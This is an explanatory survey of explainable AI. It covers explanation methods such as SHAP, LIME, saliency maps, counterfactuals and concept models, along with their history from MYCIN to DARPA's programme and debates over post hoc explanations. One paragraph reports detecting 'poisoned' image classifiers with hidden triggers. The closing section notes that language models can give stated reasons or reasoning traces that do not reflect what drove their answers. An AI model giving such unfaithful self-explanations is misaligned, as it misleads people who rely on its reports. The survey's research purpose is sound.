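# Explainable AI: explanations for experts and lay people, and their use in finding flaws in models

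## What explainable AI sets out to do, and for whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people, from the engineers who build a model to the applicants, patients and defendants whose cases it processes.

A bank might use a model to help decide who gets a loan. The bank has records of past loans, with each borrower's income, debts, age and address, and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure searches these records for patterns that go with repayment and stores the result as numbers in a program, which is the model. When someone applies for a loan, the model predicts, say, a 30 per cent chance of default, and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why, the loan officer may have no answer. The model may combine its inputs through millions of numbers, so that nobody at the bank can follow the calculation,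 or the bank may have bought it from a supplier that keeps the workings secret. A model whose workings a person cannot follow, for either reason, is called a black box.

An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. For a model that assesses loan applications, "Your debts are too high for your income" explains one output, and "Debt counts for more than anything else" describes general behaviour, though either can be untrue. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, faithful or not. If the model actually marks applicants down for living in a certain postcode, the explanation about debts is unfaithful but plausible, and the applicant would probably accept it. A faithful explanation would name the postcode, and it would be useful because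 it would strike most people as wrong.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and individual users should be able to understand these explanations. The explanations should also be faithful, meaning that they correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence.

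### Goals that can pull apart

Much of the field's appeal comes from the expectation that people who see why a model produces its outputs can notice bad reasons and have the model corrected. People also want explanations for other reasons. A loan officer needs to know when to rely on the model and when to overrule it, the bank has to justify its refusals, and refused applicants want grounds to contest them. Scientists sometimes hope to learn about the subject itself, since a model that predicts a disease well may have picked up a pattern that physicians missed. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, lists debugging, accountability, appropriate reliance and decision support among the reasons to explain. The reasons in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) include checking that decisions are fair and gaining scientific knowledge.

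One explanation may not serve every aim or audience, and an explanation that reassures people can hide a fault in the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately constructed an example. They took court records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features a risk model should use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and failures to appear.

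The model was a short set of if-then rules that anyone could read. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either these rules or one of three simplified explanations, each of which reproduced the model's outputs in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1 per cent said yes, compared with 88 per cent of those whose explanation left out race and gender and mentioned the two wanted features.

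An explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs without giving the reason for them, because features can overlap. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which two inputs always have the same value, the model uses only the second, and the explanation mentions only the first. The explanation matches every output but names the wrong input. They define fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the average disagreement between the outputs of the explanation E and the black box B. Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness because it compares only outputs.

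The percentages don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people, because there were only about ten students per version and the explanations were designed to mislead. Letting students query the explanation themselves, for instance by race or gender, partly helped. Of six further students who could do this, only one trusted the model.

An explanation can reassure people even when nothing in it is false or distorted. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 online participants a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. All participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of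 similar candidates. This information was accurate but didn't reveal how the model worked.

The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. It also followed the model more often when the model was wrong, which is called over-reliance. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues had left out the feature scores that would have revealed what the model was doing, so their study does not show how people would have done with a better explanation.

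### Who the explanations are for

The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) quotes Jonathon Phillips, a co-author of the NIST draft, who warned that an explanation that satisfies an engineer "might not work for someone with a different background". In the case of the loan model, the audiences look roughly like this:

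| Audience | Knows | Wants to know | Can do on noticing a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How models learn and fail; often little about lending | How the model behaves in general, and where it breaks | Change the data or the model and train it again |
| Domain expert (a credit analyst) | Lending; often little about machine learning | Whether the model's reasons make sense in the field | Overrule the output and report the pattern |
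| Lay user (a branch clerk) | The customer and the procedure | Whether to go along with this output | Refer the case to someone else |
| Person affected (the applicant) | Their own circumstances | Why this happened and what would change it | Complain, appeal or supply new facts |

People do not always fit one audience category. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts audiences by their goals and knowledge into developers, validators, operators and subjects. It warns against sorting them by professional title, since people with different titles can want the same thing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that non-experts may care about a single prediction or a group of predictions, while machine-learning experts may care more about the model's general behaviour.

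The word "expert" has two meanings in this literature. In slides on the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Matt Turek lists an "AI expert", who designs and debugs the system, and a subject-matter expert, who tests and evaluates it. The two can miss different things. A radiologist may not realise that a model could use a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray to predict pneumonia, despite knowing that the tag has nothing to do with the disease. A developer knows that models often pick up such things, but may not know which marks matter medically. A report that "experts" found a flaw, or failed to, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind they were.

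The X-ray tag is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A model that depends on one has a model flaw, a systematic defect that affects a whole class of cases. A single error is one wrong output, whatever its cause. Either can occur without the other. If a clerk mistypes an income, the loan model may refuse a good applicant even though nothing is wrong with the model. The X-ray model may be right about thousands of patients because it relies on the tag, and start to fail only when the hospital changes its tags.

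A person needs to know the right answer to catch a single error, but finding a flaw in the model requires recognizing a pattern across cases. This is hard for people who see one case at a time, and they usually cannot repair the model either. A physician who distrusts an output can ignore it, but the flaw remains for the next patient unless a developer learns of it.

### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

An early form of explainable AI was meant to let one person do both jobs. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. It used if-then rules that its builders had collected from medical experts, rather than learning from data. Each rule had a number for the strength of the evidence. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that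 it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project team's own account, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realized that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis turned this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

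*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, the screen shows the rule under consideration, including the conditions already established and the one still open. If that condition holds, the rule would conclude that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that knowing the family will help to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the rule that established a given fact, or gives the reply "You said so" if the fact came from the physician.

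Davis's program TEIRESIAS turned this display into a repair tool. In an example from *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979), MYCIN has attributed a bloodstream infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which led MYCIN to list *Pseudomonas* and applies only when the organism's family is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says the family should have been known.

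TEIRESIAS then lists the rules that might have established the family, marking the condition on which each one failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with these rules, so he concludes that one is missing and types it in. TEIRESIAS misinterprets his English at first. He corrects the interpretation and accepts a further condition that similar rules usually contain, and the program runs the case again. Adding the one missing rule corrects all three mistakes. With the family established, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule, which requires the family to be known, now identifies the two missing organisms.

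The demonstration is weak evidence about physicians. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and "Dr. Davis" is listed in the program's log as the author of the replacement, so the user in the session appears to have been the program's author. He also knew the right answer before he started looking. The mechanism did work, but it depended on an unusual property of MYCIN. The rule on the screen was a translation of the rule that had produced the output, so the explanation was almost guaranteed to be faithful. It used terms a physician knew, and changing the rule changed the program.

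Even these explanations did not suit everyone. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* recounts that when Stanford researchers reused them in GUIDON, a teaching program, they found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations could do for a student. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, one reason was that the explanations referred only to rules and goals. They could show which rule applied but not why it was true. A reminder of the rule was enough for a physician who already knew the medicine, but a student also needed the justification.

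The team's history names five reasons to explain a program's reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A survey of 200 physicians had shown that good explanations were their most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. So from early on the team wanted both to persuade users and to find bugs, and it relied on the same display for both.

### Why learned networks broke the link

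Rule-based systems were expensive to build and handled the complexity of the real world poorly. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the agency's programme, describes the problem of explainability as partly a result of AI's success. Researchers got better performance from machine learning, in which the system constructs its own internal representations, but lost the readable trace of inference steps that rule-based systems provided.

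A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations rather than written rules like MYCIN's Rule 184. The calculations depend on a large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. A developer can print every step between input and output, but the steps are arithmetic, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a physician could call true or false. A physician who recognises that the network has missed something also can't fix it by typing in a rule, because developers usually change a network through more data and more training. Most explanations of such models therefore come from a separate method, applied afterwards. The first thing to check is whether such an explanation matches the network's computation, a question there was little reason to ask about MYCIN.

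### DARPA's programme

In its call, DARPA asked for methods that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The methods were meant more for people who depend on a system's output than for its developers. One example was an intelligence analyst who must weed out false alarms and decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further. Another was a test operator who must judge how an autonomous system will behave on missions its designers did not plan for.

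The call ranked the goals of explanation by difficulty. The easiest was for the user to understand individual decisions. A harder one was to understand the model's overall strengths and weaknesses, and the hardest was to identify and correct its mistakes. DARPA doubted that most machine-learning techniques of the time could support this last goal. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), include "How do I correct an error?" among the questions a user should be able to answer, but their evaluation framework lists correction, the feature TEIRESIAS had been built around, as optional "extra credit".

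Work began in May 2017 and ran for four years. Eleven teams developed explainable systems for data analysis, autonomous systems or both. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Gunning and Aha describe a test in which users perform a task with a new system that gives full, partial or no explanations, and a conventional system that gives none serves as a baseline. The comparison matters because a new system might help its users simply by being more accurate.

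*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by the programme's managers and lead evaluator. They count about 12,700 participants in its user studies, roughly 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher, and regard the careful design of such studies as one of the programme's main lessons. They also report that the programme dropped two plans. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model that could predict which explanations would work. This proved too ambitious, but the team produced descriptive models that helped with the evaluations. The teams were also supposed to compete on common test problems, but the programme chose variety instead. That probably produced more ideas, but it made the results harder to compare.

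The retrospective expresses cautious optimism that models can be explainable without being less accurate, contrary to an old assumption. Turek cites a technique that checks whether an image classifier is using the same kind of evidence it used in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent.

The findings about users are more mixed. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but this preference is weak evidence that the explanations helped them. Turek reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, that they helped more when the AI was wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. In one study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than the patient's condition, so a person can understand a model well without knowing whether it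 is right.

The result closest to flaw-finding concerned "poisoned" classifiers, image models with a hidden trigger that makes them give wrong answers. A person using an explanation tool detected these classifiers better than the automated systems available in September 2020 alone. Gunning and colleagues still concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that the field lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

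### Kinds of evidence

In its call, DARPA planned three levels of testing: automated checks, quick online studies, and supervised sessions with realistic tasks. Researchers now draw on a wider range of evidence. Tests without users can measure whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether anyone would notice a problem. Case reports describe real flaws that people found with the help of an explanation. However, they rarely mention the times when people had an explanation and noticed nothing, so they can't be used to work out a success rate.

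Experiments with planted flaws can show whether explanations help people find flaws, because the researchers know what there is to find. Davis's deleted rule was an early example. It also illustrates the weakness of the approach, since a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a natural one. Correction experiments also test whether a person's objection to an explanation improves the model.

Trials with professionals usually measure decisions case by case, so they give more information about single errors than about model flaws. Experiments with lay people often also measure trust and agreement, both of which can rise while detection falls, as they did in the bar-exam study. Direct comparisons of novices and experts show how much prior knowledge matters, provided the researchers specify which kind of expertise they mean. Only observation of workplaces and of the law shows whether people consult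 explanations without being asked, and whether anyone repairs the model after they report a flaw.

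## How explanations are produced

To make a model explainable, a developer can train a glass-box model, which is simple enough that a person can read what it computes. More often, developers train a black box and then use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation. Some post hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even on a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret, while others need access to its internal calculations.

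An explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers use global explanations to find the dominant inputs and check that the model is physically realistic, and local explanations to examine failures and anomalies.

### Shapley values

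Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. Suppose a loan model uses only two warning signs, low income and high debt. It predicts a default risk of 0.20 for an applicant with neither sign, 0.30 for low income only, 0.50 for high debt only and 0.80 for both. An applicant with both signs might ask how much each contributed to the increase from 0.20 to 0.80. The answer isn't obvious, because low income adds 0.10 to the risk when debt is low and 0.30 when debt is high.

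The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each feature contributes:

| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Debt first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Income receives 0.20 and debt 0.40, which sum to 0.60. For n features, the score of feature i is

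φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method, SHAP, on this formula. In the loan example, "absent" means that the applicant lacks the warning sign. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over the values the missing input could take. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. If the average risk were 0.35, the applicant's scores would sum to 0.45 instead of 0.60.

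Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and the starting value sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. Someone must still decide what "absent" means before the credit can be divided this way.

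The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30, so exact calculation is slow and software usually works from a sample. Another common shortcut is to treat the features as independent, but the method may then query the model about impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Palar and colleagues list highly correlated features among the conditions that standard explanation methods handle poorly.

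Lay people can read the Shapley values as a short bar chart. The chart can show that a model relies on a feature it should ignore, such as a postcode, but it is less good at showing a flaw in how the model combines features. In the loan example, 0.20 of the rise occurs only because the two signs appear together, and each sign's Shapley value includes half of that. Nobody could tell from the scores of 0.20 and 0.40 if the model gave too much weight to this combination.

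### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the black box's behaviour around one case. LIME first breaks the case into recognisable parts, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It creates thousands of variants by removing parts at random and records the black box's output for each. Then it fits a linear model to these outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The user sees a short list of parts with their weights in the linear model.

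LIME fits the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). L measures how much g differs from the black box f, πₓ gives more weight to variants close to the input x, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out explanations that use more than ten words.

LIME's result depends on the weights. For the loan applicant with both warning signs, there are only four variants. If all four count equally, LIME gives income 0.20 and debt 0.40, the same as the Shapley values. If nearly all the weight falls on the closest variants, income gets about 0.30 and debt about 0.50, because these are the drops in risk from removing one sign while the other remains. Both results describe the model correctly, but they measure slightly different things. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes LIME's procedure return Shapley values for any number of features.

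Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a machine-learning practitioner might be able to read a small network of probabilities, while lay people may prefer a few weighted features. In one of their examples, a patient's ID number happens to correlate with the diagnosis in the data. Accuracy tests on the same data would not reveal this problem, but a list of weighted features could, because the ID number would appear in it.

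LIME explains a prediction in terms of parts of the input, such as image patches, so it can't show a flaw that can't be described in terms of those parts. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible. A short linear explanation also fails when the model behaves erratically even among close variants of the input, though LIME can measure how badly the explanation fits and report this to the user.

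### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects an image model's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", changes as a pixel changes. For a grey image, each pixel's value in the map is |∂S/∂p|, where S is the class score and p is the pixel's brightness. This takes one backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, so it is fast but requires access to the network's internals.

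According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), these maps tend to be noisy. A common alternative, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to a larger visual pattern. It weights each channel by its average gradient, sums the channels and keeps the positive values, which gives a coarse but smoother heat map.

Gradients can also miss an input's influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has a single input x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it alone determines the output.

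Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

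Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black mark gets a score of zero even if the model relied on it. The method can also disagree with Shapley values. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and these go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness under four sets of conditions.

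A physician can see that a heat map is bright over a hospital's tag instead of the lungs without knowing machine learning. Heat maps are suited to revealing flaws like this, where the model relies on a specific part of the image. If the model relied on the overall contrast of a particular scanner, the map might have no bright spot that reveals the flaw.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Suppose the bank lends when the predicted risk is below 0.40. The applicant with both warning signs has a risk of 0.80. Without the low income the risk would still be 0.50, but without the high debt it would be 0.30, so the counterfactual is "If your debt had not been high, you would have got the loan." If the bank instead refused loans at a risk of 0.30 or more, both signs would have to be absent. The applicant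 can't tell from an attribution score, such as 0.20 for income, whether a higher income would change the decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals mainly for the people affected by decisions, who could use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

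λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target y′, and the second measures the distance from the original input x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The distance has to make pounds of income comparable with pounds of debt or years of age. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. If this is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, a £15,000 rise in income counts as 1.5 and a £4,000 cut in debt as 1. If either would secure the loan, the search returns the cut in debt. This distance also favours changing few features, which keeps the explanation short.

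Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student, the model would have predicted an average grade if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been white. This showed that the model depended on race. The explanations for white students changed only the exam score, so they would not have revealed this flaw. A model may therefore use a forbidden feature even if one person's explanation doesn't mention it.

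The search can also produce changes that make no sense. It gave fractions and negative numbers for race until Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values. It treats features as independent, so it may change a person's job without the change in income that would come with it.

### Examples from the training data

Example-based methods explain an output by showing other cases. The simplest ones find past borrowers whose records, or whose internal representations in the model, most resemble the applicant's. Others look for the training cases that most affected the output. A past borrower's influence is how much the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that borrower. Retraining for each borrower would take too long, so these methods estimate the change.

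People without technical training can look at similar cases and judge whether the comparison is fair. Influential cases are especially useful to developers because they point to problems in the data. If the cases behind a puzzling refusal all come from one branch, that branch may have recorded late payments as defaults. But examples don't show which features the model used, so viewers have to guess what the cases have in common, and nobody in the bar-exam study guessed correctly.

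### Concepts

Physicians think in terms of bone spurs and aneurysms, which don't correspond to single pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a network is sensitive to a concept the user chooses.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) can test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in one of the tests. The network converts each picture into internal numbers called activations, and a simple classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from the rest. This gives a direction v that stands for "more striped". For each zebra photograph, TCAV then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise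 the zebra score, which it does if the dot product of the score's gradient and v is positive. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this holds.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, even a meaningless one. The procedure therefore repeats the test, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discards concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

Because the user only has to supply examples, a domain expert can test a network using concepts from their own field. Kim and colleagues tested a model that graded diabetic eye disease and found that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease influenced its "mild" grade. The physician they consulted wanted the model to give this aneurysm less weight, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and can't change the model. The user must also suspect that a concept matters before testing it, so a radiologist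 who tested only medical concepts would never find the hospital's tag.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from its input, then uses only those concepts to make its final prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) apply this to knee X-rays. Their model estimates ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and predicts the severity of arthritis from them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and get a new prediction. The best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller typical error than a standard network on knee X-rays (0.42 against 0.44 on a four-level scale), but a higher error rate in identifying 200 bird species (19.9 against 17.5 per cent).

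Such models originally needed training images with every concept labelled by hand. In newer versions, a language model proposes the concepts and an image-and-text model detects them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a continuing problem called leakage. A concept's value is often a graded number, which can carry other information about the image. If f learns to use that information, the number labelled "bone spur" no longer represents only bone spur, and correcting it may not have the expected effect. Developers can reduce leakage by training the stages separately or allowing only yes-or-no values.

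The first stage can also be flawed. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post hoc methods to the concept predictions and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. A model could therefore detect "bone spurs" from a hospital's tag, and a radiologist who read only the list of concepts would not notice. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes between correcting the predicted concept and editing the image so that the concept appears or disappears. Both change the prediction for one case, but neither repairs the model, because the trained model stays the same.

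### Glass-box models

Short rule lists and small decision trees are glass-box models, but the most flexible common type is the additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[Y] is the predicted average outcome, such as the risk of default. β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a correction for a pair of features. The function g converts E[Y] to a scale on which these terms can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds when the outcome is yes or no.

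If g leaves the risk unchanged, the loan model fits this form exactly. It starts at 0.20, adds 0.10 for low income and 0.30 for high debt, and adds another 0.20 when both are present, for a total of 0.80. The pairwise term shows the combined effect that the Shapley values divided between the two features.

Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, note that statisticians knew such models long before machine-learning researchers rediscovered them. A popular modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, first released as software. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), training builds the curves by taking one feature at a time, fitting a small decision tree to the remaining errors, adjusting the curve slightly and moving on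 to the next feature, for up to ten thousand rounds. The same paper cites tests in which the model was about as accurate as XGBoost, a leading black-box method for tables of data.

A credit analyst reads the model by looking at one graph per feature. The horizontal axis might show debt, and the height of the curve shows how much each level of debt adds to or subtracts from the prediction. To get the prediction for one applicant, the analyst reads every graph at that applicant's values and adds up the heights. The model therefore provides both a global view and what *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls exact local explanations.

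An implausible curve can help people find a flaw in a model before the flaw harms anyone. Suppose the curve for debt rises steadily but drops above £100,000. An analyst might realise that the bank only lent to people with that much debt when a wealthy relative guaranteed the loan. The pattern in the bank's records is real, but it would make the model approve heavily indebted applicants who have no guarantor. A developer can then change the curve directly, much as developers could change a rule in MYCIN.

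With 30 features, these models have 30 curves and up to 435 pairs of features, more than most people would examine. The curves are also useful only if the features mean something to the reader, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray would not help.

### Rudin's case against post hoc explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models used in areas such as medicine and criminal justice should be understandable without a separate explanation. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

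An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can still give the wrong reasons for them, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof showed. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

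Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which helped it correct the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age and past crimes was equally accurate. With a questionnaire that long, if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the completed forms will contain a mistake.

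When a post hoc explanation looks wrong, the flaw may be in the model or in the explanation, so a developer has to troubleshoot both. With a glass-box model, a strange curve shows how the model itself behaves.

A practical reason to use post hoc methods is that many organisations already have a black box that works. Kim and colleagues note that replacing it can be costly, whereas a post hoc method requires no retraining. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. If an explanation helps a physician predict how different inputs would change the output, she understands something useful about the system.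 *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that local explanations can reveal details that a global view misses, and calls for testing and refining them instead of abandoning them.

Rudin's logical point is also weaker than it seems, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. "High debt raised this applicant's risk more than low income did" is true of the loan model even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Rudin answers that the missing part may be the part that matters. Saliency maps for one photograph of a dog looked essentially the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". They showed which part of the image mattered to the network's output, but not how the network used that part.

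Rudin has the better case when the aim is to find flaws in tabular models. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect spurious cues, and they base much of their defence on better decisions in individual cases. Rudin's case is weaker for images and text, where the raw inputs have no readable curves. Rudin expects developers to build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but no glass-box model comes close to large language models on text.

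### Explanations from language models

A large language model can answer questions about its own output in plain words. If a bank clerk asks one to assess an application and then asks why it recommended refusal, it generates the reason like any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It does not look up the calculation behind the recommendation. Anyone can read the answer, and a clerk might notice an improper reason in it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, but the model can also give an acceptable reason that played no part in the recommendation.

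Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before they answer. The trace is more closely connected to the answer than a reason given afterwards, because the model takes the trace as input when generating the answer. It can show that the model misread a document or considered a shortcut. The answer may still depend on something that isn't in the trace, and following a long technical trace takes time and knowledge of the subject.

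In conversational explanation tools, the language model turns a user's question into a computation on another model. Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, built one for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use from temperatures and past consumption. The language model receives the question, the conversation so far and descriptions of 20 functions. If a user who has just looked at case 38 asks what the prediction is and how to change it, the language model calls one function to compute the prediction for that case and another to search for counterfactuals. Other functions compute SHAP scores or the effect of a change the user proposes, such as raising the indoor temperature by five degrees.

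The numbers in the answer come from these functions, so they are as faithful as the underlying method, provided the language model has chosen the right function. The best of four language models chose correctly for 94 per cent of test questions and the weakest for 74 per cent. TalkToModel, an earlier system with a fixed grammar, had reached 76.8 per cent in its own tests. When the model chooses the wrong function, the user may get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, so Krjutškov and colleagues make the system describe what it is about to compute. Three energy specialists who tried the tool preferred it to a dashboard with the same explanation methods. However, users can find only the flaws that those methods can reveal, and only if they ask the right question.

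Researchers also try to describe what happens inside a language model. They record its activations on a large amount of text and train a second network to express each set of activations, a, as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

a ≈ Σ sᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a pattern, known as an internal feature, and sᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most patterns on any given text. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a pattern is strongest and labels it, for example, "mentions of poverty". Researchers can then strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the output changes. In a model that assesses loan applications, this could reveal that decisions depend on poverty even though it is absent from the model's stated reasons. A bank clerk could read the label but not check it, because the work requires access to the model's internals and the skill to judge whether a label fits,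 so it mainly serves specialists.

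## Tests of explanations without human users

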